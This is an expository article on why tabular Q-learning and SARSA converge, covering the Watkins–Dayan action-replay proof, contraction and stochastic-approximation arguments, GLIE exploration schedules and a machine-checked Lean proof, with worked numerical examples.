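# Convergence of Q-learning and SARSA, and safety definitions that do not depend on it

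## Action values, the two update rules, and three meanings of convergence

Q-learning and SARSA are algorithms for reinforcement learning, the part of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error how to collect as much reward as it can. Both keep a table with one entry for each pair of a situation and an action. Each entry is an estimate of how much reward will follow if the agent takes that action in that situation. After every step the agent corrects one entry, and the two algorithms differ in a single term of the correction.

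Christopher Watkins introduced Q-learning in his Cambridge doctoral thesis, *Learning from Delayed Rewards* (1989), and sketched a proof that the table entries eventually become correct. Watkins and Dayan (1992) gave a full proof in *Q-Learning*. Rummery and Niranjan (1994), two Cambridge engineers, introduced SARSA. They found the existing theory's restriction to finite problems too limiting for many real tasks and wanted to replace the table with neural networks. SARSA had no convergence proof until Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues (2000) proved that the table-based version converges, in *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*. Some later definitions of safe learning rely on these theorems, and how well the theorems can support them depends on what converges.

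### States, rewards and action values

The task is usually modeled as a Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability P(s′|s,a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, and an average reward R(s,a) for taking a in s. "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the present state and action. In a finite MDP both sets are finite, so the table is finite too.

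A policy, π, is a way of acting: π(a|s) is the probability that the agent takes action a when it is in state s. An agent that follows a policy receives a stream of rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, and the return is their discounted sum:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ, where 0 ≤ γ < 1, makes later rewards count less. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about 35% as much as the same reward now, and a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 instead of growing without limit.

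The action value is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following π from then on:

Q^π(s,a) = E[G | start in s, take a, then follow π]

The first action need not be one that π would choose. This makes action values useful, because the agent can compare an action it would normally take with one it would not.

An optimal policy is one that does as well as possible from every state, and Q* stands for the action values under such a policy. Q* satisfies the Bellman optimality equation:

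Q*(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) max_b Q*(s′,b)

The optimal value Q* of an action in a given state is its average immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state, averaged over the possible next states. Q* appears on both sides of this equation, but in a finite MDP with γ below 1 the equation has exactly one solution. Watkins and Dayan noted that the values Q* are unique even though there may be several optimal policies. An agent that has Q* can act well without a model of its world by taking the action with the largest value in its current state.

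For example, suppose a machine has one state and two buttons. Pressing A gives a reward of 1, pressing B gives 0, and the machine returns to the same state after either press. With γ = 0.9, the best policy is to press A forever, for a return of 10. So Q*(A) = 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, and Q*(B) = 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. Q*(B) is nearly as high as Q*(A) because it is the return from pressing B once and then acting optimally.

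### Two corrections to the same entry

If the agent knew P and R, it could solve the Bellman equation directly. Q-learning and SARSA are for an agent that does not know them and has only its own experience. Suppose it takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in s′, where its next action is a′. The two rules are:

Q-learning: Q(s,a) ← (1 − α) Q(s,a) + α [r + γ max_b Q(s′,b)]

SARSA: Q(s,a) ← (1 − α) Q(s,a) + α [r + γ Q(s′,a′)]

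The expression in square brackets is the target, a new estimate of the action's value. The step size α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the old entry moves towards the target. At 0 nothing changes, and at 1 the target replaces the entry. Only the entry for (s,a) changes. SARSA is named after the five things its rule uses: state, action, reward, next state and next action.

In one example step, the old entry Q(s,a) is 2, the reward is 1, γ is 0.9 and α is 0.5. The next state has two actions, with entries 5 and 3, and the agent takes the action with entry 3.

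| | Q-learning | SARSA |
|---|---|---|
| Next-state value in the target | 5, the highest entry | 3, the entry for the action taken |
| Target | 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5 | 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7 |
| New Q(s,a) | 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 5.5 = 3.75 | 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 3.7 = 2.85 |

Both columns use the same experience, so the whole difference of 0.9 comes from a choice the agent made after action a had already taken effect. A Q-learning agent can update as soon as it sees s′, while a SARSA agent has to choose its next action first.

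The Q-learning and SARSA targets differ because they estimate different things. The Q-learning target estimates the value of a if the agent always takes the action with the highest value in its table from s′ onwards, whatever it actually does there. This makes Q-learning an off-policy method, meaning that the agent learns about one policy while following another. The SARSA target estimates the value of a given how the agent actually behaves, including when it takes lower-valued actions, so SARSA is on-policy.

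Both targets also contain an entry from the table being updated. Early in learning that entry may be badly wrong, so an update can move Q(s,a) away from its true value. The convergence theorems show that the errors still shrink to zero, a surprising result that needs proof.

### Why the agent would ever take the action worth 3

The greedy choice is the action with the highest entry in the table. An agent that always makes the greedy choice can fail to discover a better action. If the two-button machine's table starts with 0 for A and 5 for B, the greedy agent presses B. Each press gives no reward and shrinks B's entry by a fixed fraction (5% when α is 0.5). The entry therefore never reaches 0, and the agent never presses A, the button that gives a reward.

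The agent therefore explores by occasionally trying an action that does not look best. The most common scheme is ε-greedy exploration. With probability ε, the agent picks at random from all available actions, and otherwise it takes the greedy action. With ε = 0.1 and two actions, it takes the greedy action 95% of the time and the other action 5% of the time.

In the worked step, an ε-greedy SARSA agent with ε = 0.1 would use an average next-state value of 0.95 × 5 + 0.05 × 3 = 4.9, so its average target would be 1 + 0.9 × 4.9 = 5.41. The Q-learning target is always 5.5. SARSA's average target is 0.09 lower because the agent sometimes explores at the next step, and this lowers SARSA's estimate for the action that led there.

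Singh and colleagues distinguished an algorithm's learning policy, which determines what the agent does while it learns, from its update rule, which determines how experience changes the table. ε-greedy exploration belongs to the learning policy, and the two formulas above are update rules. Any learning policy can be combined with either rule. The two rules coincide under a purely greedy learning policy, because the agent then always takes the action with the highest entry. No theorem guarantees that such a learner finds the best policy, and it fails on the two-button machine. Singh and colleagues pointed out that greedy learning had nevertheless produced the best backgammon program of the day and strong systems for elevator control and space shuttle scheduling.

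### Three claims inside one word

A statement that Q-learning "converges to the optimum" may refer to the table of action values, the policy one could read off that table, or what the agent does. Some of these can reach the optimum without the others.

In the first meaning of convergence, which concerns the table of action values, every entry Q(s,a) approaches Q*(s,a) with probability 1 as the number of steps grows without limit. Watkins and Dayan proved this for Q-learning, provided, among other conditions, that every action is tried in every state infinitely often. Their theorem has little to do with behaviour, because it does not require each piece of experience to begin in the state where the previous one ended. The data could be shuffled records from disconnected trials rather than the continuous experience of a single agent.

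The claim about the greedy policy is that, from some point on, the action with the highest entry in each state is an optimal action. In a finite MDP this follows from convergence of the table. Let Δ be the smallest gap, over all states, between the value of a best action and the value of an action that is not best. Once every entry is within Δ/2 of its true value, no inferior action can have the highest entry. On the two-button machine Δ is 1, so errors below 0.5 are harmless. Convergence guarantees that the errors fall below Δ/2 for good after some finite time. It does not tell anyone when, since an agent that does not know Q* does not know Δ either. (Where two actions are exactly tied for best, the greedy choice may flip between them for ever, at no cost.)

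The greedy policy can be optimal even if the action values do not converge to the optimal values. If a SARSA agent on the two-button machine always presses at random, it gets an average reward of 0.5 per step, for a discounted return of 5. Its action values therefore converge to 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5 for A and 4.5 for B. These are far from the optimal values of 10 and 9, but A still ranks above B, so the greedy policy is optimal.

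The third meaning of convergence is that the actions the agent takes become optimal. Suppose the random presser uses Q-learning instead. Its table converges to 10 for A and 9 for B, so the greedy policy correctly presses A. But the agent still presses B half the time, so its return stays at 5, while the optimal return is 10. Replacing random pressing with ε-greedy, with ε fixed at 0.1, raises the return to 9.5, but the agent's behavior still doesn't become optimal because it never stops exploring.

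Singh and colleagues objected that earlier theorems for Q-learning guaranteed that the values would converge in the limit but gave no useful guidance on how to act in the meantime. They proposed exploration that fades but never stops, so that the agent's behaviour also approaches the optimum. Values and behaviour are more closely linked in SARSA, because its table estimates the value of the agent's own behaviour and can approach Q* only if that behaviour becomes optimal in the limit. However, as exploration fades, the agent adapts more slowly to changes in its environment. An agent whose exploration never fades keeps its ability to adapt but gives up optimal behaviour.

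Permanent exploration can change which policy is best. Singh and colleagues gave an example with three states, two actions, l and r, and γ = 0.9. In state y, the better action for an agent that never explores is r, with a value of 75.8 against 74.9 for l. But in another state, z, r is a bad choice, and an agent that sometimes acts at random will sometimes take it there. When half of all actions are exploratory, the better action at y becomes l, by 58.8 to 58.6. These differences are small, and the example shows only that the reversal can happen, though Singh and colleagues added that the difference can be larger in other environments.

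If that half-random agent uses Q-learning, its table converges to Q*, and the greedy policy read from the table takes r at y. That policy is optimal for an agent that has stopped exploring, but r is the worse choice for this agent because it still explores. SARSA exists partly for such cases. Singh and colleagues had in mind a robot learning in a dangerous environment, where an on-policy learner accounts for the losses from its own exploration and tends to avoid places where exploring goes badly.

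All three claims, that the values converge, that the greedy policy becomes optimal, and that the agent's behaviour becomes optimal, are also about a limit. A real agent runs for only finitely many steps, and it may compute its values with a neural network to which none of the theorems above applies. This raises the question of whether a definition of safe learning may assume any of these claims. One prominent definition, for agents that a human operator sometimes interrupts, assumes much of this, while another does not require optimality at all.

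## Why tabular Q-learning converges

Of the three claims, the convergence of the table to Q* has the strongest support, and several independent proofs establish it for Q-learning. Watkins wrote in *Turing Award 2025*, a page of recollections, that Peter Dayan, then a graduate student at Edinburgh, contacted him to point out that the proof sketch in Watkins's thesis did not establish convergence with probability 1. Their joint paper closed this gap.

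### The theorem and its conditions

The theorem of Watkins and Dayan concerns a finite MDP with γ below 1 and an agent that uses a lookup table. Let α_k(s,a) be the step size that the agent uses the k-th time it tries action a in state s. Suppose that the rewards never exceed some fixed size, that every step size is at least 0 and below 1, and that for every pair (s,a)

α₁(s,a) + α₂(s,a) + α₃(s,a) + … = ∞

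α₁(s,a)² + α₂(s,a)² + α₃(s,a)² + … < ∞

Then every entry Q(s,a) converges to Q*(s,a) with probability 1. Runs in which some entry fails to converge are possible, just as a fair coin could land heads forever, but their total probability is zero.

The condition that the step sizes for each state-action pair sum to infinity already requires infinite exploration. Regehr and Ayoub (2021) pointed out in *An Elementary Proof that Q-learning Converges Almost Surely* that the sum can be infinite only if the agent visits the pair infinitely often, since no single step size exceeds 1. Watkins and Dayan conceded that this is a strong demand, but argued that no method could guarantee an optimal policy with less when outcomes are random.

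For example, α_k = 1/(k+1) meets both conditions. The sum 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … eventually passes any number, and the squares of its terms add up to about 0.64.

### The action-replay process

Watkins and Dayan used the agent's own records to construct an artificial MDP, the action-replay process, instead of tracking the errors in the table directly. The agent's current table is exactly correct for this MDP at every step of learning. They then showed that the artificial MDP comes to resemble the real one.

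Watkins and Dayan described the action-replay process in their convergence proof as a card game. At each step, the agent writes the state, action, reward, next state and step size on a card. It stacks the cards in order with the newest on top. The bottom card holds the agent's initial Q-table.

To take action a in state s, the player discards cards from the top of the deck until one records a in s. The player flips a biased coin that lands heads with probability α, the step size on that card. On tails, the player discards this card too and keeps looking. On heads, the player collects the reward on the card and moves to the next state written on it, and the game continues with only the cards below. A player who reaches the bottom card collects the starting entry for (s,a), and the game ends. Every move uses up at least one card, so the game can't go on forever.

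The best expected score from taking a in s with the whole deck is exactly Q(s,a). The proof adds one card at a time. With only the bottom card, the score is the starting entry, so the claim holds. Now suppose it holds for some deck, and the agent adds a card that records action a in state s, reward r and next state s′. For every other pair the player just throws the new card away, and Q-learning leaves those entries alone as well. For (s,a) itself, tails leaves the player with the old deck, which is worth the old Q(s,a). Heads gives r and then the best play from s′ with the old deck, which is worth max_b Q(s′,b) one step later. The expected score is therefore

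(1 − α) Q(s,a) + α [r + γ max_b Q(s′,b)]

which is the Q-learning rule. In the worked step of the previous section, tails is worth 2 and heads 5.5, and a fair coin gives the new entry of 3.75.

The proof uses the conditions on exploration and on how the step sizes shrink only to compare the game with the real MDP. With α_k = 1/(k+1), a pair that the agent has tried k times has k cards above the bottom card, and the player replays each of them with probability 1/(k+1). The bottom card has the remaining 1/(k+1). Replaying is then almost the same as drawing a past experience at random, so the average reward and the frequencies of next states in the game are sample averages, which approach the true R(s,a) and P(s′|s,a) as k grows. Other step sizes weight the cards unequally, but a standard theorem on stochastic convergence gives the same limits whenever the two conditions on the sums hold.

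The player discards cards at every move, so a long game eventually reaches the oldest cards, where the samples are few and the averages poor. Discounting limits how much these late moves affect the score. With γ = 0.9 and rewards no larger than 1, everything after the 66th move contributes less than 0.01, so only the first 66 moves need to resemble the real MDP. A thick enough deck makes this very likely. The chance that a single move takes the player below a given block of cards is at most the product of (1 − α) over the relevant cards in the block, where α is each card's step size. This product is at most e raised to minus the sum of those step sizes. Because the step sizes sum to infinity, a thick enough block makes the chance as small as one likes.

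Watkins and Dayan then bounded the remaining difference between the game and the real MDP. If the average rewards in the game are within η of the true ones, and the transition probabilities are correspondingly close, the value of any m moves in the game differs from their value in the real MDP by at most ηm(m+1)/2. For a fixed m, this bound goes to zero as η does. Therefore Q(s,a), the best score in the game, approaches Q*(s,a), the best return in the real MDP.

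### Shrinking the largest error

The card-game argument applies only to Q-learning and its close relatives. Jaakkola, Jordan and Singh (1993), in *On the Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Dynamic Programming Algorithms*, complained that such a construction hides Q-learning's connection to stochastic approximation, the theory of finding an unknown quantity from noisy measurements. Their proof appeared in a journal in 1994, and Tsitsiklis published a similar one that year in *Asynchronous Stochastic Approximation and Q-Learning*. Both proofs separate an update's average effect from the noise around that average.

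To see the average effect, suppose for a moment that the agent knows R and P. It can then replace every entry at once using the right-hand side of the Bellman equation. This replacement is the Bellman optimality operator, T:

(TQ)(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) max_b Q(s′,b)

Q* is its fixed point, the one table that T leaves unchanged. Write ‖Q − Q*‖ for the largest error anywhere in the table. Then for every pair (s,a)

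|(TQ)(s,a) − Q*(s,a)|

= γ |Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) [max_b Q(s′,b) − max_b Q*(s′,b)]|

≤ γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) max_b |Q(s′,b) − Q*(s′,b)|

≤ γ ‖Q − Q*‖

The immediate rewards cancel in the first step because they are the same on both sides. The next step holds because if no number in a list changes by more than d, the largest number cannot change by more than d. The last step holds because an average cannot exceed the largest of the numbers in it. So each application of T multiplies the largest error by γ or less. With γ = 0.9, 22 applications cut the largest error to under a tenth of its original size.

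Applying T always shrinks the largest error in the table, but it can increase the others. For example, if the two-button machine's table has entries of 0 for A and 5 for B, the errors are 10 and 4, since the true values are 10 and 9. Applying T gives 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5 for A and 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 for B, so both errors are now 4.5. The error for B grew because its target was computed from entries that were too low. But no target can be wrong by more than γ times the largest error in the table, which is why an agent can learn from its own bad estimates without the errors compounding.

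### Averaging out the noise

A real agent sees one reward and one next state, not the averages over all of them. Its update has the form

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [(TQ)(s,a) − Q(s,a) + w]

where the noise w is the difference between the target it got and the average target. Given everything that happened before, w averages zero, because the environment draws the reward and next state from the same distribution whenever the agent takes a in s. The agent's reason for taking a makes no difference.

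Jaakkola and colleagues split the error in each entry into two parts. One part, W, collects nothing but noise:

W ← (1 − α) W + α w

With α_k = 1/(k+1) and W starting at zero, W after k visits is the sum of k noise terms divided by k + 1. Its variance falls roughly in proportion to 1/k, as it does for any average of independent measurements. For other step sizes that meet the two conditions, the infinite sum of step sizes makes the influence of any single old noise term fade to zero, and the finite sum of squares limits the total variance that future noise terms can add. W then converges to 0 with probability 1, by a theorem that Aryeh Dvoretzky published in 1956. The other part of the error follows the contraction, with W as a disturbance that dies away.

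Tsitsiklis's proof repeatedly shrinks a bound on the error in the table's entries. Suppose that from some time on, no entry is wrong by more than D. The average target for every entry is then within γD of the true value. As the agent keeps updating an entry, the influence of its old value fades, and the entry ends up within γD of the true value, plus a small remainder of noise. Once every entry has had enough updates, no error exceeds γ(1 + 2ε)D, where ε is a small allowance for the noise. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the new bound is 0.918D. Repeating the argument from each new bound drives the error to zero. The argument needs an initial bound, so Tsitsiklis also had to prove that the entries stay bounded. His proof of this doesn't require bounded rewards, only rewards with finite variance.

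Tsitsiklis's proof also covers a more realistic agent, one that chooses actions based on what it has learned so far, as in ε-greedy exploration. He noted that Watkins and Dayan had implicitly treated the step sizes as fixed in advance. Since a table entry's step size is zero whenever the agent does not visit it, this also fixes the schedule of visits and so excludes such an agent. Tsitsiklis allowed the agent's choices to depend on its entire past, but not on outcomes that have yet to occur. Regehr and Ayoub later presented the action-replay proof in a form that also covers these agents.

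### What breaks without each condition

If the agent never tries an action, that action's entry keeps its starting value, which can also make the entries for other actions wrong. Suppose an agent on the two-button machine always presses A, while the entry for B starts at 20. The target for A is 1 + 0.9 × 20 = 19 whenever B has the highest entry, so the entry for A converges to 19. Its true value is 10. The entry is wrong even though the agent presses A infinitely often, because the value of A includes what the agent could do next. In the card game, a player who tries B goes straight to the bottom card, however thick the deck. A finite number of tries is not enough either, since the starting value and the random outcomes of those tries permanently affect the entry.

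A Q-table entry can converge to the wrong value if its step sizes shrink too fast, even if it is updated infinitely often. For example, the step sizes α_k = 1/(k+1)² for k = 1, 2, … have a finite sum. The weight on the starting value then tends to (1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/9)(1 − 1/16)… = 1/2. If the entry starts at 0 and every target is 10, it converges to 5, because the remaining corrections add up to too little to close the gap.

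A constant step size has the opposite defect when rewards are noisy, because the entry never settles. Consider an action that ends the task and pays 0 or 2 with equal probability, for an average of 1. With α = 0.1, the entry keeps fluctuating around 1, with a standard deviation that settles at √(α/(2 − α)), or about 0.23. If another action always pays 0.9, the entry for the better action will keep dropping below 0.9, and the greedy choice will keep switching. In the card game, about 90% of the weight stays on the newest 22 cards for the pair, so the effective sample size stops growing. A smaller constant step reduces the fluctuation but does not end it. A constant step size does no harm on the two-button machine, which has no noise to average out.

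The Markov condition fails when a state leaves out information that matters. Suppose an agent chooses between two corridors that lead to rooms it cannot tell apart, each with buttons L and R. In the left room L gives a reward of 1 and R gives 0, and in the right room the rewards are swapped. Pressing either button ends the round. The agent's table has one entry for L and one for R, shared by both rooms. If the agent goes left 80% of the time and chooses its button without regard to the corridor, the entries tend to 0.8 for L and 0.2 for R. If it goes left 20% of the time, they tend to 0.2 and 0.8. The greedy choice of button therefore depends on how often the agent went left during learning. An agent that remembered its corridor could get a reward of 1 every round.

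With γ = 1 the contraction factor is 1, so the largest error need not shrink. On the two-button machine, pressing A when it has the highest entry raises that entry by exactly α, and since the step sizes sum to infinity, the entry grows without limit. Watkins and Dayan extended their theorem to γ = 1 for tasks that are certain to end whatever the agent does, because that certainty replaces discounting. Tsitsiklis also covered some tasks that a bad policy can prolong forever, such as finding the shortest route through a network, where the agent might drive in circles. He required that every such endless policy have infinite expected cost from some starting state, and that the table stay bounded.

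The convergence proof assumes a lookup table so that updating one entry does not change the others. If entries share parameters, Q-learning may not converge to Q*, even if it visits every state-action pair infinitely often and uses suitable step sizes.

### Why the frequency of visits does not move the limit

The corridor example makes it look as though an agent's habits should always leave a mark on its table. For Q-learning in an MDP they do not, so long as each entry keeps receiving enough correction. Let d(s,a) be the fraction of time steps on which the agent takes a in s. At a given step size α, the average change in the entry per time step is

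α d(s,a) [(TQ)(s,a) − Q(s,a)]

The frequency d(s,a) scales the correction but does not change where it is zero. As long as every d(s,a) is positive, the corrections are all zero only when TQ = Q, which is true only for Q*. An agent that presses A 99% of the time and one that presses it 1% of the time both end up with 10 for A and 9 for B.

How often the agent visits each state-action pair affects how strongly the errors shrink. If the rarest pair is visited in a fraction d_min of time steps, the contraction factor per time step, for a step size of 1, rises from γ to 1 − d_min(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9 and d_min = 0.01, this is 0.999 instead of 0.9. In *Turing Award 2025*, Watkins showed a half-trained Q-learning agent on a grid of 500 by 500 cells. The agent moved heavily through regions where it had not yet found an effective policy and showed visible "path habits" elsewhere. The Q-table at that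 stage still depends on where the agent has been, although the values it converges to do not.

The proof works even if long-run visit frequencies do not exist. An agent might spend a thousand steps in one part of its world, then a million in another, and so on, so that the fraction of time it spends in each part never settles. Tsitsiklis chose his method partly because another technique, which replaces the noisy updates with a differential equation, would have required well-defined average frequencies. The shrinking-box argument requires only that every entry eventually receives enough further correction, however long that takes.

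If each state-action pair has its own step-size counter, as with α_k = 1/(k+1), it is enough for the agent to visit every pair infinitely often, however rare the visits become. If all pairs share one clock, so that α = 1/t at time step t, the agent must visit every pair often enough for the step sizes at those visits to sum to infinity. For example, a pair visited only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on receives step sizes of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16…, which sum to only 1, so about 29% of the weight stays on its starting value forever.

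As long as every state-action pair is still visited infinitely often, changing which actions a Q-learning agent takes does not change the values its table converges to. This holds even if an operator sometimes overrides the agent's choices. SARSA is on-policy, so the same interventions can change its limit.

### The machine-checked proof

Convergence proofs of this kind are easy to get wrong. In *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory*, Zhang (2025) listed several published results whose proofs later turned out to have serious errors or gaps. He therefore proved Q-learning's convergence in Lean, a proof assistant, which accepts a proof only if every step follows by formal rules. Vajjha and colleagues had already checked a version of Dvoretzky's theorem in another proof assistant, Coq, in *Formalization of a Stochastic Approximation Theorem* (2022), but according to Zhang nobody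 had gone on to derive Q-learning's convergence formally.

Zhang's main theorem makes different assumptions from the one in the 1992 paper. The agent follows a single fixed policy throughout. Under that policy, it must be able to get from any state-action pair to any other, and its returns to a pair must not be limited to a regular cycle, such as every second step. The step size at time t is 1/(t+2)^ν for every pair, with ν strictly between 2/3 and 1. Zhang did not use a separate counter for each pair because practitioners rarely do. He also checked a version in which the agent's samples are drawn independently from one distribution. That version allows any positive step sizes whose sum is infinite and whose squares have a finite sum.

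The lower limit of 2/3 on ν is a requirement of Zhang's proof method, not of Q-learning itself. His method measures progress with a smooth quantity, but the largest error in a table is not smooth, because it has a kink wherever a different entry becomes the worst. He replaced it with a p-norm, which adds up the p-th powers of all the errors and takes the p-th root. For large p, this is close enough to the largest error to preserve the contraction. He then grouped the time steps into blocks long enough that the agent's starting point has little effect by the end of a block, so the noise within each block nearly averages out. The sizes of these blocks force ν above 2/3. Computing the expected update several steps ahead, which a human reader would do in one line, took about 1,000 lines of Lean, roughly a tenth of the project.

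Requiring a fixed policy excludes an ε-greedy agent whose greedy action changes as its table changes. Tsitsiklis's theorem covers that agent, but it is proved only on paper. Zhang expects the machine-checked version to need major changes before it can handle changing policies. He names SARSA among the harder cases because the agent's path and its table continually influence each other.

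## Why SARSA converges only when exploration is controlled

In Q-learning, the table affects which entries the agent visits and updates, but how often it visits them does not move the limit. In SARSA the agent's choices also enter the target. The average SARSA target for taking a in s at time t is

R(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) Σ_b π_t(b|s′) Q(s′,b)

where π_t is the learning policy at that moment. Q-learning has max_b Q(s′,b) in place of the inner sum.

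If the agent follows one fixed policy, the weights π_t(b|s′) never change, and SARSA converges to that policy's action values by the same kind of argument as for Q-learning. For example, the random presser's entries on the two-button machine converge to 5.5 and 4.5. But an agent that learns in order to act better has to use its table to choose actions, so each update can change the policy and therefore the values that SARSA is estimating.

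Watkins and Dayan's card game does not model SARSA's update, because a player who replays a card continues with the best play from s′, whereas SARSA's target depends on the action the agent took there. Singh and colleagues noted that no published convergence theorem directly covered SARSA, and believed their convergence results were the first for any on-policy control algorithm.

SARSA needs controlled exploration mainly because its average target changes with the policy, not because the next action is random. In *A theoretical and empirical analysis of Expected Sarsa*, van Seijen, Van Hasselt and colleagues (2009) studied a variant whose target uses the average over the next actions instead of the entry for the one taken. In the earlier worked step with ε = 0.1, Expected SARSA's target is always the average, 5.41, instead of sometimes 5.5 and sometimes 3.7. This makes the updates less noisy,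 but van Seijen and colleagues proved convergence under the same conditions as for SARSA.

### Greedy in the limit, with infinite exploration

SARSA's table can approach Q* only if exploration fades towards zero but never stops. Singh and colleagues gave the name GLIE, for "greedy in the limit with infinite exploration", to learning policies that meet both demands:

1. In every state that the agent visits infinitely often, it takes every action infinitely often.
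2. In the limit, with probability 1, the agent takes the action with the highest entry in its current table.

Their Theorem 1 concerns a finite MDP with γ below 1 in which the agent can get from any state to any other. It requires a lookup table, a GLIE learning policy, rewards with finite variance, and step sizes for each state-action pair that meet the two conditions from the Q-learning theorem (an infinite sum and a finite sum of squares). Under these assumptions, with probability 1, SARSA's table converges to Q* and the learning policy converges to an optimal policy.

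Q-learning with a GLIE policy has the same two guarantees, although its values would converge even if exploration did not fade. Nanda and Chen (2025), in *A Minimal-Assumption Analysis of Q-Learning with Time-Varying Policies*, pointed out that more recent results on SARSA's speed of convergence do not ensure that it reaches Q*. Those results require a policy that changes only slightly when the Q-table changes, which rules out policies arbitrarily close to greedy.

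### SARSA as Q-learning with a fading error

The proof rewrites SARSA's target as Q-learning's target plus an extra term:

r + γ Q(s′,a′) = [r + γ max_b Q(s′,b)] + γ [Q(s′,a′) − max_b Q(s′,b)]

The extra term is zero when the agent takes the greedy action at s′ and negative when it takes a lower-valued one. Its average size is γ times the sum, over the non-greedy actions, of each action's probability times the gap between its entry and the highest one. In the worked step, this average is 0.09 when ε = 0.1, which is the difference between the two average targets, and 0.009 when ε = 0.01.

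By the contraction argument, Q-learning's average target differs from the true value by at most γ times the largest error, ‖Q − Q*‖. SARSA's differs by at most γ‖Q − Q*‖ + c_t, where c_t is the largest average size of the extra term at time t. Earlier theorems required a strict contraction, with no c_t. Singh and colleagues stated a lemma that allows c_t as long as it tends to zero and the variance of the targets grows no faster than the square of the largest error. They noted that the existing proofs needed only small changes and that the lemma also follows from a proposition in a textbook by Dimitri Bertsekas.

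A fading error c_t doesn't stop the entries from converging to their true values. Suppose first that c_t never exceeds some number c. If no entry is wrong by more than D, further updates bring every entry to within about γD + c of its true value. Repeating this drives the error down to at most c/(1 − γ), the value of D at which γD + c equals D. On the two-button machine with ε fixed at 0.1, the gap between the entries settles at 1, so c is 0.9 × 0.05 × 1 = 0.045 and the bound is 0.45. SARSA's entry for A converges to 9.55, which is 0.45 below its true value of 10. With ε = 0.01 it would converge to 9.955. If ε keeps falling towards zero, c_t eventually stays below any positive c, however small, so the remaining error also goes to zero. The lemma doesn't require c_t to fall at any particular speed.

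### Why the values stay bounded

The extra term is the chance of a non-greedy action multiplied by a difference between entries. That chance tends to zero, but the extra term might not if the entries could grow without limit.

Singh and colleagues closed the gap by bounding SARSA's table between two others. The upper one is an ordinary Q-learning table that starts with the same entries and receives the same experience in the same order, with the same step sizes. At the start, no SARSA entry exceeds the corresponding Q-learning entry. If this still holds at some later step, Q(s′,a′) in the SARSA table cannot exceed the highest entry for s′ in the Q-learning table. SARSA's target therefore cannot exceed Q-learning's, so the inequality still holds after the update. The lower table works the same way but uses the smallest next-state entry instead of the largest.

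The upper table converges to Q*, and the lower one converges to the values under the worst possible behaviour, because taking a minimum shrinks errors just as taking a maximum does. Both are therefore bounded, and so is SARSA's table, which lies between them.

On the two-button machine, the upper table tends to 10 for A and 9 for B. The lower table tends to 1 for A and 0 for B, the returns from pressing each button once and then B forever. As long as the agent keeps trying both buttons, SARSA's entry for A ends up in the range from 1 to 10, however the agent explores. These bounds alone don't determine where in the range it ends up. If exploration fades out, the entry tends to 10.

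### Schedules that fade without stopping

Singh and colleagues proved that two common ways of exploring are GLIE if the agent reduces exploration at the right speed. For ε-greedy exploration, the schedule is

ε = c/n(s), with 0 < c < 1

where n(s) counts the agent's visits to state s. Since n(s) grows without limit, ε tends to zero and the agent becomes greedy. With m actions, the chance of any given action at the i-th visit is at least c/(m·i), and these chances sum to infinity because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … does.

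If the probabilities of trying an action add up to infinity, the agent tries it infinitely often with probability 1. For independent events, this is the Borel–Cantelli lemma. The agent's choices are not independent, since each one changes the table that guides the next, so Singh and colleagues used an extension of the lemma that lets each probability depend on everything that happened before. They also had to show that the agent keeps returning to every state. Suppose it eventually stayed within a smaller group of states forever. Every state can be reached from every other, so some action in the group has a positive chance of leading out. The agent would take that action infinitely often, so with probability 1 it would leave the group infinitely often, which is a contradiction.

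With this kind of exploration, the agent rarely presses the non-greedy button on the two-button machine. If c = 0.5, it does so with probability 0.25/i at step i, which averages about 3.6 times in the first million steps and about 5.3 times in the first billion. If the table starts with 0 for A and 5 for B, the chance that the agent has never pressed A is still about 2.6% after a million steps, though it goes to zero as the number of steps grows.

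If ε falls as 0.5/n(s)² instead, the chances of pressing A have a finite sum. The agent then has a 64% chance of never pressing A. Both schedules make the agent greedy in the limit, but 0.5/n(s)² breaks the condition of infinite exploration.

Visits must be counted separately for each state. If ε were c/t, with t the time since learning began, the exploration probabilities for a state visited only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16, ... would have a finite sum. *On the Convergence of SARSA with Linear Function Approximation* (2022) describes having to keep these counts as a drawback of the result, because the agent's policy then depends on how long it has been learning as well as on its current state.

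Boltzmann exploration, also called softmax exploration, makes the chance of action a proportional to e^(βQ(s,a)). With β = 0 the agent chooses at random, and as β grows it concentrates on the highest entry. Singh and colleagues' schedule is

β = ln n(s) / C(s)

where C(s) is the current gap between the highest and lowest entries for s. The lowest-valued action then has 1/n(s) times the chance of the highest-valued one, so every action has a chance of at least 1/(m·n(s)), and the sum is again infinite. C(s) stays bounded if the rewards do, so β tends to infinity and the policy becomes greedy.

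If the entries are 5 and 3, then at the hundredth visit β is about 2.3 and the agent takes the lower-valued action about 1% of the time. If a third action has an entry of 4, the agent takes it about 9% of the time. An ε-greedy agent would take the actions with entries of 4 and 3 equally often. *On the convergence of projective-simulation-based reinforcement learning in Markov decision processes* (2019) gives a similar condition for a different learning algorithm: softmax exploration is GLIE if β tends to infinity no faster than a constant times a logarithm.

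### When exploration never fades

Many agents keep ε constant. Singh and colleagues analysed this case as part of a broader class, rank-based policies. In each state, the agent ranks its actions from highest to lowest Q-table entry and takes the i-th ranked action with a fixed probability T(i), where T(1) ≥ T(2) ≥ … and the probabilities sum to 1. For ε-greedy exploration with m actions, T(1) is 1 − ε + ε/m and every other T(i) is ε/m.

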